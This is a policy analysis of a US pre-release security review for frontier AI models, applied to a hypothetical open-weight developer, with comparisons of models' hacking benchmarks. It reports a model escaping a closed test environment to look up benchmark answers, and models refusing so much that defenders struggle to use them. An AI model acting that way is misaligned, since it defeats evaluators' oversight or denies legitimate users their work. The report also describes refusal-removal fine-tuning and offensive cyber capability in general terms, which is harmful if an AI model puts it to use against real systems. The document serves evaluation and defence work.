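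## How a pre-release check of an open-weight model would work

The government has published no procedure for reviewing open-weight models. However, the June order gives steps for covered frontier models in general, and people briefed on the framework have described some of its handling rules. The example below applies those steps to Tamarack, an imaginary American company with 60 employees that plans to put the weights of a new programming model online on 1 March. Nobody has confirmed that an open-weight model would go through the steps in this way, so "presumably" and "would" mark inferences.

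### Asking whether the model is covered

In early January, Tamarack asks the government whether its model is a covered frontier model. The company can make a rough guess beforehand by running ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The test gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, also lists ExploitBench scores for several closed models, so Tamarack could compare its model's score with those. A high score would be a good reason to ask, but a low score wouldn't show that the model isn't covered, because the NSA's tests and threshold are secret.

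Unlike the developer of a closed model, which keeps control of its product, Tamarack presumably has to assess what other people could turn its model into, since further training could push a model from just below the threshold to above it. Officials could set a lower threshold for open-weight models, or train the model further themselves before measuring it. Neither approach has come up in reports of the plan.

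### Handing the model over

Officials reportedly prefer to review models that are close to release. This matters more for Tamarack than for a closed developer, which can keep changing its model after launch. The leading companies asked to continue A/B testing during development, giving different versions of a model to different users and comparing the results. The White House agreed, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. But Tamarack will publish a file that other people will copy and build on for years. If it retrains the model after the review, even to fix a minor fault, officials will have tested a different model from the one the public gets.

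The June order does not specify whether officials would get a copy of the weights, but two tests from the summer of 2026 suggest they would want one.

The Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This is the closest precedent for the planned review, because two governments measured a model's hacking ability before anyone could download it. But the two bodies could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models.

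CAISI had more freedom with GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. It downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It also reproduced two of the developer's published results to check that a setup mistake wasn't making the model look weaker than it was. Both reports appeared after officials told CAISI in June to pause publication, so by late July the pause had either ended or had exceptions.

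Tamarack would give up less by sharing its weights with officials than OpenAI or Anthropic would, because those companies depend on keeping theirs secret and Tamarack plans to publish its own on 1 March. A theft in January would still do serious harm, because attackers would get the model before defenders did and Tamarack could no longer decide against releasing it. An open-weight model would therefore need the secure storage and access logs that the framework reportedly requires just as much as a closed one, at least until it is published.

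### What the test would have to measure

When CAISI tests a closed model, it measures the model's ability and the company's safeguards separately. For the ability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, it used versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with "system-level" safeguards, such as filters, switched off. For the safeguard tests, it used the public versions. Good safeguards can make up for worrying ability in a closed model, as they presumably did with GPT-5.6.

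Tamarack can't compensate for its model's hacking ability in the same way, because people who download the weights can run the model without Tamarack's filters and remove its refusals. Testing what the model refuses still helps predict what careless or unskilled users will get from it, but gives little idea of what a determined attacker could do.

Even without tampering, refusals can be a poor guide to a model's danger. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. It refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no bad intention. CAISI noted that these tests measured only how easily someone could misuse the model through the wording of requests, so the danger could be greater.

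Testers would therefore need a version of Tamarack's model with the refusals removed. In July, CAISI left the built-in refusals in place on every model it tested. That probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's score for writing exploits, because the model attempted the tasks, but a model that refused more often would have scored below its actual ability. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that developers may add superficial safeguards to do well in tests if nobody tests the model after tampering with it.

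The test would also need good tools. A model that hacks usually works inside a program that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again after a failure. After 1 March, anyone could build a better program for Tamarack's model than the one used in the test. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says its results probably slightly understate the best that open-weight models can do, because UK AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

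The number of attempts matters too, especially for a cheap model. UK AISI had models attack a simulated company network, allowing up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. At list prices, an attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. With $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with Opus or about 840 with DeepSeek. UK AISI usually made ten attempts with each model, which is reasonable for comparing models but could miss an attack that works one time in a hundred.

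Further training on new examples is the hardest thing to test for. People can also merge the model with another, cut parts out of it or compress it. Casper and colleagues cite research in which each of these changes weakened a model's safety, and they found no standard procedure for testing a model after such changes. As far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported training it for harm before release to see how dangerous it could become.

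### The gpt-oss study

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with expert staff and more than a million dollars for computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch.

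The researchers trained one version to almost never refuse by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. For hacking, they trained a version on 264 puzzles from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line with standard hacking software, and the training reinforced whatever led it to a solution. It could also browse the web, except for sites they knew contained the answers.

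The researchers then compared the original gpt-oss and the altered versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model. They tested the models on professional-level puzzles kept out of the training and on five simulated networks where a model had to carry out a whole attack. The hacking training seemed to help slightly with the puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and o3 still did better. None of the models, including o3, completed an attack on any of the networks without hints.

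The training achieved little, partly because the original model had never refused these hacking tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing. The browser hardly helped either, since the trained model didn't try to use it 74% of the time. The model failed mostly because it was bad at long tasks in general. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early.

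Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful solutions, added at most four percentage points. Repeated tries might have helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve three-quarters of the professional puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching downloaded source code for flaws could make that many tries, but one attacking a bank's live systems would probably get caught.

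OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company uses that label for abilities that would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI then released the model.

The study has considerable limits. Its training puzzles included no real, previously unknown flaws, and its tools were basic compared with systems in which one model delegates work to others. For hacking, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the results do not show whether gpt-oss gave attackers anything better than the open-weight models they could already download. OpenAI was also judging its own product. It published only an outline of the training and kept the altered models private, which was sensible but makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

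The study's age is a bigger problem for applying its results now. In 2025 gpt-oss failed largely because it was poor at long tasks, and models have since become much better at them. If Tamarack's model is good at long tasks, training it on exploits might improve it much more than it improved gpt-oss. The study is therefore much more useful to officials as a method than as evidence that further training is harmless.

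Wallace and colleagues also warned against judging each release only by how much it adds to what is already available. If every new open-weight model is slightly better at hacking than the last, each one can pass such a test, and the public will eventually have a very dangerous model. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem.

### Trusted partners and leaks

Suppose officials get Tamarack's model on 15 January and use the full 30 days. Trusted partners can have it on 14 February, about two weeks before the public. When OpenAI chose early customers for GPT-5.6, it sent the government a list and got feedback, but could not say how officials made their decisions, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Tamarack would presumably also send a list, of say 15 banks, power companies and software firms, and get feedback.

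Tamarack would also have to decide what these partners receive. If it ran the model on servers it controls, the model would in effect be closed for those two weeks, but the company would need to rent and secure those servers. Campus Technology notes that the largest developers already have the infrastructure for controlled early access, while smaller ones have fewer resources.

Some partners would prefer to have the weights. A bank, for example, may not want to send its source code to a small company's servers, and PYMNTS lists private hosting among the attractions of open-weight models for banks. But giving every partner the weights would create 15 more copies, each within reach of a partner's staff and anyone who breaks into its network. The risk of a leak grows with every partner, and a single leak would end the head start for all of them. If, for illustration, each partner had a 1% chance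 of leaking the file in those two weeks, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14%.

Casper and colleagues discuss some arrangements between hosting a model and handing it over. The developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, so that a partner's copy would not work alone. This slows the model down because the two parts have to communicate constantly, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. The developer could also tie the model to special secure hardware, but few small companies could afford that. Encryption can let a model run while its weights stay scrambled, but this is practical only for models far smaller than the leading ones.

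They also describe watermarks, hidden patterns that identify a particular copy of a model. Tamarack could put a different one in each partner's copy so that it could tell who had leaked the model. That might make partners more careful, though it wouldn't get the file back. Tamarack would probably do best to host the model for most partners and give the weights, if to anyone, only to those with a strong need for them.

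### What could follow a bad result

Suppose officials tell Tamarack in mid-February that its model, with its refusals removed, can break into an ordinary company's network without help. The June order gives the officials no power to forbid publication. Campus Technology reported that a group of Democratic senators asked the administration in August what appeal or remediation process developers would have. The government has published neither such a process nor the result a model needs to pass, so Tamarack and the officials would have to discuss what to do next.

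The obvious response is to delay the release, which helps only if defenders use the time. A high score on ExploitBench would give them nothing to repair, because Chrome's developers have already patched the flaws in that test. To find new flaws, Tamarack's partners would have to run the model on their own current software and fix what it found. If the company is willing to wait an extra month, the partners would probably make better use of it than the testers would.

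Some partners may have done this work already with a stronger closed model. UK AISI describes the months by which open-weight models trail closed ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. Those defenders would gain little from a delay to Tamarack's model, but a rural hospital that has never had access to those systems could gain more if it has someone to install the patches.

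Tamarack could instead release something weaker. Adding refusals would be easy but would not stop an attacker who can remove them. Developers have also tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous skills, but according to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have repeatedly restored them with fairly little retraining. The effect of leaving dangerous material out of the original training data seems to last longer, at least for biology. But Tamarack would have to retrain its model from scratch, and nobody knows whether filtering the data works for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Within a few weeks, the company could realistically do little more than publish a smaller or earlier model and keep the strongest one on its servers. Officials would presumably want to test that weaker model too.

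Tamarack could instead publish no weights and sell access to a closed model. It would then have to pay for servers and would lose the customers who wanted a model they could run themselves. For a company of 60 people, that could be much harder than a month's delay.

Tamarack could also release the weights on 1 March despite the result. Officials could try to stop the release under export law, but they would have to act before the weights were online.

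If the company later regretted releasing the model, it could do very little. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

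### Whether 30 days is enough

A month seems to be enough for standard tests. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared a week after the model's launch, though it was much narrower. Testers at both institutes now have these benchmarks set up and can compare results with those from many other models, so they could presumably assess Tamarack's model about as quickly.

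But neither assessment included retraining a model to make it more dangerous. If the standard tests of Tamarack's model also took 22 days, officials would have eight days left for retraining it, discussing the results with the company and deciding what to tell defenders. They could do some of this during the standard tests, but the retraining is open-ended. Testers have to choose the examples, the method and the amount of training, and each choice can change the result. Casper and colleagues consider it impractical to try every combination and say researchers do not yet know which ones testers can safely skip.

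OpenAI also had advantages that government testers would lack. Its researchers were retraining a model their own company had built, with the same software OpenAI uses for its other reasoning models. Officials would be starting with an unfamiliar model, and they might need more than a million dollars of computing for each review to imitate the attacker Wallace and colleagues had in mind. Tamarack could hardly be expected to pay for that, and it has not been reported whether the government would under the framework.

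Tamarack could do the retraining before the 30 days begin and let officials check its work. This would save time, but a company that wants to publish has a reason not to try hard to make its model look dangerous. Officials could instead ask to start earlier. The order's 30-day limit applies to access under the framework, and the order doesn't seem to stop a developer from offering more time under a separate agreement with CAISI.

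A pre-release test cannot cover tools invented later, but officials can retest an open-weight model at any time because they can keep a copy and do not need the developer's permission. In July, UK AISI was planning to test Kimi K3 again once its weights were public. If a later test found greater hacking ability, officials could not recall the weights, but a hospital could use the result to decide which of its systems to fix first.

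## What GPT-5.6-level hacking ability means and how close open-weight models are

No published score defines the GPT-5.6 level, and the government's tests are secret, so outsiders must estimate it from public tests. On those, the best open-weight models were clearly behind GPT-5.6 in July 2026. By 8 December, an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The White House official had named Mythos-class models alongside GPT-5.6, so Kimi K3.1 Pro has arguably met the Mythos half of the condition on one set of tests.

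### Three kinds of hacking test

OpenAI tests its models on capture-the-flag puzzles like those in the gpt-oss study. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes a set of 63 of them. They cover web applications, code-breaking and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). A computer can mark the answers, so the results are easy to compare.

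But people design these puzzles to be solved, so a model doesn't have to work out whether a flaw exists or whether the target is worth the time. The puzzles are also public, so some of the solutions may have been in the model's training data. And they quickly become too easy for new models. OpenAI chose these 63 because GPT-5.3 Codex rarely solved them, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 96.7%. With scores that high, the test can't measure how much better the next model is.

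Other tests use flaws in real software, and they differ mainly in how much help the model gets. ExploitGym has 869 known flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. It gives the model a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it, and the model has to turn that into a working attack, with no partial credit. ExploitBench, the test of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, provides the developers' fix but no triggering input. It awards credit for each of 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code. SEC-bench Pro gives only the flaw's rough location and type, and the model has to find the flaw and prove it exists by causing a crash.

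The flaws in these tests already have patches, so a high score shows skill but doesn't mean the model can break into an up-to-date browser. Some evaluators therefore test models on current products, where nobody knows what flaws exist. A low score on such a test is hard to interpret, because the model may be weak or the product may have no flaw that anyone could find. Both kinds of test usually cover only one program, so they show little about what an intruder could do after breaking into a hospital's network.

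Testers measure hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. The best known is UK AISI's The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines on four connected networks. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No one defends the network, setting off an alarm has no penalty, and the designers made sure there was a route to the end. A model that succeeds could therefore still fail against a company that was watching for attacks. When a model stalls, UK AISI cannot always tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task.

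### What GPT-5.6 and the Mythos models can do

OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 "High" for hacking, one level below "Critical", its top rating. A High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could write working exploits without human help for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

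To check for Critical ability, OpenAI had Sol spend days looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. Sol found credible flaws in how these programs handle memory. It got further with one of them than GPT-5.5 had, turning a crash into some control over the program, but it never produced a complete exploit. According to OpenAI, Sol searched widely enough, and its main weakness was in judging which leads deserved more work.

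The security firm Irregular got similar results on FrontierCyber, its test of how well models find unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%, but none in the hardest group. One flaw it found let users with read-only access to a widely used database system change and delete data. Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, a set of long attacks with several stages. Sol solved 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 28%.

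UK AISI's tests showed a larger improvement over GPT-5.5. Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in 2. A second network, Doing Life, has antivirus software on every machine. Sol reached step 21 of 23 there in three attempts but never finished. UK AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if it already had access to them and someone told it to attack.

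The two evaluators disagree about how much GPT-5.6 added. Irregular considers it equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger, but UK AISI's results on The Last Ones suggest a large improvement. If Irregular is right, an open-weight model that catches up with GPT-5.5, which dates from April, has almost reached the GPT-5.6 level.

Mythos Preview, the April model that alarmed Washington, did about as well as GPT-5.6 on The Last Ones. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed that network in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish 6 successes from 7. The later version was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In the same round of testing, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones 3 times, one more than in OpenAI's report.

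The spring and July scores on UK AISI's expert-level puzzles aren't directly comparable. In the spring, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By July, GPT-5.5 had 85.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol had 95.0%. GPT-5.5 can hardly have improved that much by itself, so the tasks or the conditions had presumably changed. The 26-point gap between Mythos Preview and Sol therefore doesn't show that Sol is that much better.

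### GPT-5.6 is several models

All three GPT-5.6 models have the High rating, but their hacking ability differs. On OpenAI's puzzles, the smallest model, Luna, scored higher than GPT-5.4 but lower than GPT-5.5. An open-weight model could therefore match Luna and still be weaker than GPT-5.5, which dates from April. Officials presumably mean Sol when they refer to GPT-5.6, although no account of their remarks specifies which model.

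Even Sol isn't a fixed standard, because OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna in August and kept the July versions running in some products. Sol's scores also depend on how long it is allowed to think about each problem, so the July report gives curves rather than single numbers for many of its tests. A developer who wanted to know whether its model had reached the level would have to ask which version of GPT-5.6 officials meant, and at what setting.

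OpenAI offers defenders it has vetted two kinds of access. Daybreak Blue provides Sol without the filters that run on OpenAI's servers, but Sol's training still makes it refuse some requests, such as testing the defences of a live system. For that work, Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model introduced in August. OpenAI trained it to refuse less and do better at certain tasks.

The White House official named GPT-5.6, so the public model is the natural standard for skill. But once attackers remove an open-weight model's refusals, it behaves more like GPT-5.6-Cyber, except that nobody has vetted its users. An open-weight model with the same skill as Sol would therefore be more useful to a criminal than Sol is.

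### Open-weight models from July to December

In July UK AISI published results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had picked as candidates for the leading open-weight model, so the comparison leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models and Nvidia's models. GLM-5.2 was the stronger of the two. It did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, but on The Last Ones it only matched the older Opus 4.5, stalling after step 11 on average.

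Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched that month, did better. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 on average and completed the network once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The difference between K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably real, because if they had the same chance of success, a split as uneven as one completion against seven would occur only about one time in fifty.

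The two institutes nevertheless described K3 in almost the same terms as UK AISI had used for GPT-5.6, as able to attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access. That description covers whether a model can ever succeed, and K3 succeeds much less often. The lower success rate matters less when the target doesn't notice failed attacks, because the attacker can keep trying. At one success in ten, 12 independent attempts would give about a 72% chance of at least one success, roughly the same as Sol's chance on a single attempt. A company that monitors its network would probably notice some of the failures, but a small clinic with no security staff might not.

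K3 was further behind at writing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20.

Irregular later ran K3 on its own machines. Its paper *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model with a confirmed success on CyScenarioBench, where GLM-5.2 had solved nothing. K3 made some progress on FrontierCyber but solved none of it. Irregular thought K3 trailed the best closed models more in reliability than in knowledge, because it was worse at keeping a long operation on track after setbacks.

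The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two days after WIRED reported the White House plan. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for more safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The American government did not yet have a procedure for holding back open-weight models for safety checks.

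GLM-5.3 was an improvement, but it was probably not at the GPT-5.6 level. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model. Sol had completed 7 of 11. The totals differ, so the two models may not have faced the same scenarios, but Sol's lead is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

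Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. The model still scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, up from 33.3% for K3. A version trained with the cyberattack material scored 90.5%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%.

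These are a company's figures for its own model and a competitor's, and the test may be small. All four percentages match a test of 21 tasks, with 17, 7, 19 and 18 solved. If the test had 21 tasks, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer because of the data removal, and its score differs from that of DeepSeek's model by one task. The result is still discouraging for anyone hoping to make open-weight models safe by filtering their training data, since K3.1 Pro became far better at exploits than K3 despite the filtering. But Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the filtering presumably didn't remove what K3 had already learned. The experiment therefore shows little about a model trained on filtered data from the start.

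UK AISI tested K3.1 Pro independently in December and found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. UK AISI called it the first open-weight model to reach this level. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network, presumably Zero Energy, which has better defences and no attack route planted in it. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, but OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did in every run they finished, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

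The table collects the results that are close enough to compare. A dash means that it has no matching score.

| Test and conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos-class models | Open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: 10 attempts at a 32-step network attack, with up to 100 million tokens each for the open-weight models | 7 completed (July 2026) | Mythos Preview, later version: 6 completed (model first announced April 2026) | Kimi K3: 1 completed, 17 steps on average; GLM-5.2: 11 steps on average (July 2026) | OpenAI; AISI; UK AISI and CAISI |
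| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks solved at least once | 7 of 11 (July 2026) | – | Kimi K3: first confirmed success; GLM-5.2: none (2026) | OpenAI; Irregular |
| FrontierCyber: unknown flaws in current products | 19 of 197 (July 2026) | – | Kimi K3: none; GLM-5.2: none (2026) | OpenAI; Irregular |
| Three newer networks with stronger security | – | Mythos 5: about equal to Kimi K3.1 Pro (December 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: about equal to Mythos 5 (December 2026) | AISI |
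| UK AISI's hardest network | Not completed (December 2026) | Mythos 5: not completed (December 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: not completed (December 2026) | AISI; AISI |

All three models scored zero in the last row, so the tie does not show that they are equally good. Sol is well ahead of the open-weight models tested in The Last Ones and Irregular's two tests, but those models, K3 and GLM-5.2, are older than K3.1 Pro.

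Cheating is another reason to be cautious about any single score. Constantin says that in August K3 escaped from a closed test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A tester who doesn't notice the cheating will record it as skill at the benchmark's task, though the escape is worrying in a different way.

### How a lag in months is worked out

The simplest way to measure how far an open-weight model is behind is to find the first leading closed model that did about as well and count the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched February's Opus 4.6 on short tasks, so it was four months behind. On The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so it was almost seven months behind. UK AISI based its July estimate of four to seven months on these two comparisons. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

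Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, and the longer lag is based on a small number of simulated networks, which UK AISI regards as weaker evidence. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the leading models. The estimate describes the best open-weight model at each time, and others can be much further behind.

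A second method combines many tests into one scale. Testers use the results of which models solved which tasks to estimate how hard each task is and how able each model is. CAISI's scale works this way, and each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. Testers can then fit a line to the best closed models' scores over time and see when it passed the open-weight model's score.

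The research organisation Epoch AI has a similar index for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on the index, scores where the leading closed models did six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. That gap fits badly with the Axios headline about GLM-5.3 being nearly as good as American AI. The index is probably the better guide because it draws on several tests.

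Irregular's history of CyScenarioBench gives a rougher estimate, that open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve any of the benchmark. Closed models began to solve some of it in early 2026, and the first open-weight model to do so was K3, whose weights Moonshot had planned to publish by late July.

All these figures show how old a level of ability was when an open-weight model reached it. They predict when open-weight models will reach the next level only if those models keep improving at the same pace. In July that was doubtful, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever measured, and the institute warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. K3.1 Pro's match with Mythos 5 is good evidence that one open-weight model has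 done so. UK AISI now thinks the gap has broadly held.

### Why general benchmarks can mislead

General tests often make open-weight models look closer to the leading models in hacking ability than they are. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind on Epoch AI's general index and six to seven months behind on its hacking index. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. In hacking tests, however, GPT-6 Astra completed Zero Energy whenever a run finished, while K3.1 Pro could not complete UK AISI's hardest network.

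Officials who rely on a model's general scores can also underestimate its danger. CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was comparable to GPT-5.2 overall, but its hacking ability was comparable to that of Opus 4.6, a newer model.

Training probably explains much of the mismatch. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results with exploits. If a developer trains a model partly on a closed model's answers, and the closed model's safeguards block questions about exploits, those answers will contain plenty of good programming but very little hacking. A developer can also leave hacking material out on purpose, as Moonshot did. Hacking also requires skills that most coding tests don't measure, such as abandoning a bad lead after six hours. The NSA's secret tests may avoid this problem by measuring hacking directly, but a developer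 that can see only public scores has to be careful about which ones it trusts.

### When open-weight models reach the level

OpenAI began the limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026. If open-weight models lag four months behind, they would reach its level of hacking ability on 26 October 2026. With an eight-month lag the date would be 26 February 2027, and with a twelve-month lag, 26 June 2027. Counting from the public release on 9 July would make each date about two weeks later.

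The evidence points to the early end of the estimated dates. UK AISI's range of four to seven months gives late October 2026 to late January 2027, and Epoch AI's six to seven months gives late December to late January. In the most recent comparison, the lag was near the short end of UK AISI's range and below Epoch AI's. K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. The lag is a little under five months if measured to the planned release of K3.1 Pro's weights, which is the more useful date for security because Moonshot could still withdraw the model before then.

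K3.1 Pro's result doesn't prove that it has reached the GPT-5.6 level, because Mythos 5 is a different model, but it makes this likely for attacks on networks, where Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well. Whether K3.1 Pro has reached that level at exploits is less certain, because K3 was far behind in July and the evidence of K3.1 Pro's large improvement since then comes from Moonshot's own test. Moonshot acknowledges that K3.1 Pro is behind the best closed models, but by October those were considerably stronger than GPT-5.6.

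A twelve-month lag now looks unlikely. An eight-month lag would be plausible if officials required an open-weight model to match Sol on every kind of test, including finding unknown flaws, where K3 had no successes. If officials instead raise the standard as the best closed models improve, the results on Zero Energy suggest that open-weight models are still well short of it.

These dates are for the best open-weight model from any country, and the closest so far are all Chinese. Moonshot would probably not have volunteered K3.1 Pro for an American review, and its weights were due online in early November anyway. The plan could realistically bring in only American developers, whose models may reach GPT-5.6's hacking ability later. If the best American open-weight model were four months behind K3.1 Pro, for example, it would match K3.1 Pro in late February 2027. By then, attackers would have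 had a comparable Chinese model for more than three months.

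## Attempts to see the framework and to replace it by law, August to December 2026

On 4 August, officials went through the framework with selected companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House planned to share the details only with companies taking part in the review. Researchers, members of Congress, allied governments and most developers of open-weight models had to rely on leaks. Over the next four months, more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the text, a nonprofit sued for it, and members of Congress proposed laws that would set up a different system.

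### The dispute over secrecy

In his June order, Trump classified the government's hacking tests and the threshold for covered frontier models. He did not classify the framework or require officials to publish it, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), so officials could choose whether to release it.

The White House official who announced on 3 August that the framework was complete gave no real reason for withholding it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the official telling reporters that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

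Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". Secrecy is a poor fit for a voluntary scheme because a developer has to know the terms before it can sensibly accept them. A small company with an open-weight model could learn them only if officials invited it in.

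Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats had raised the same problem in their letter before the briefing, according to Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Besides the risk of losing customers to foreign models, they worried that developers who didn't know what officials would object to in a "black-box" process could make their models refuse too much. The letter, published as Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), mentions a leading model that refused so often it was hard to use for investigating and stopping break-ins.

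On 9 September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Twenty-eight organisations signed the letter, according to Rocco, who announced it for Americans for Responsible Innovation. That advocacy group led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the signatories included the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute, and the consumer group Public Citizen. The coalition argued that secrecy could entrench the most powerful AI companies and leave open-source companies uninformed.

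Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks for the framework's standards, requirements and structure, but accepts that the government may have good reasons to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security.

That seems a reasonable division between what officials should publish and what they should keep secret. If officials published the list of trusted partners, foreign spies would know which banks and power companies held an unreleased model and could try to steal it from the least careful. If they published the threshold, a developer could train its model to score just below it. But neither danger is a reason to hide how a developer asks for a review, how it can dispute the result, or whether open-weight models are included.

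Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that the White House was keeping the framework secret on 6 October and that Democrats were still pressing it for answers.

### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

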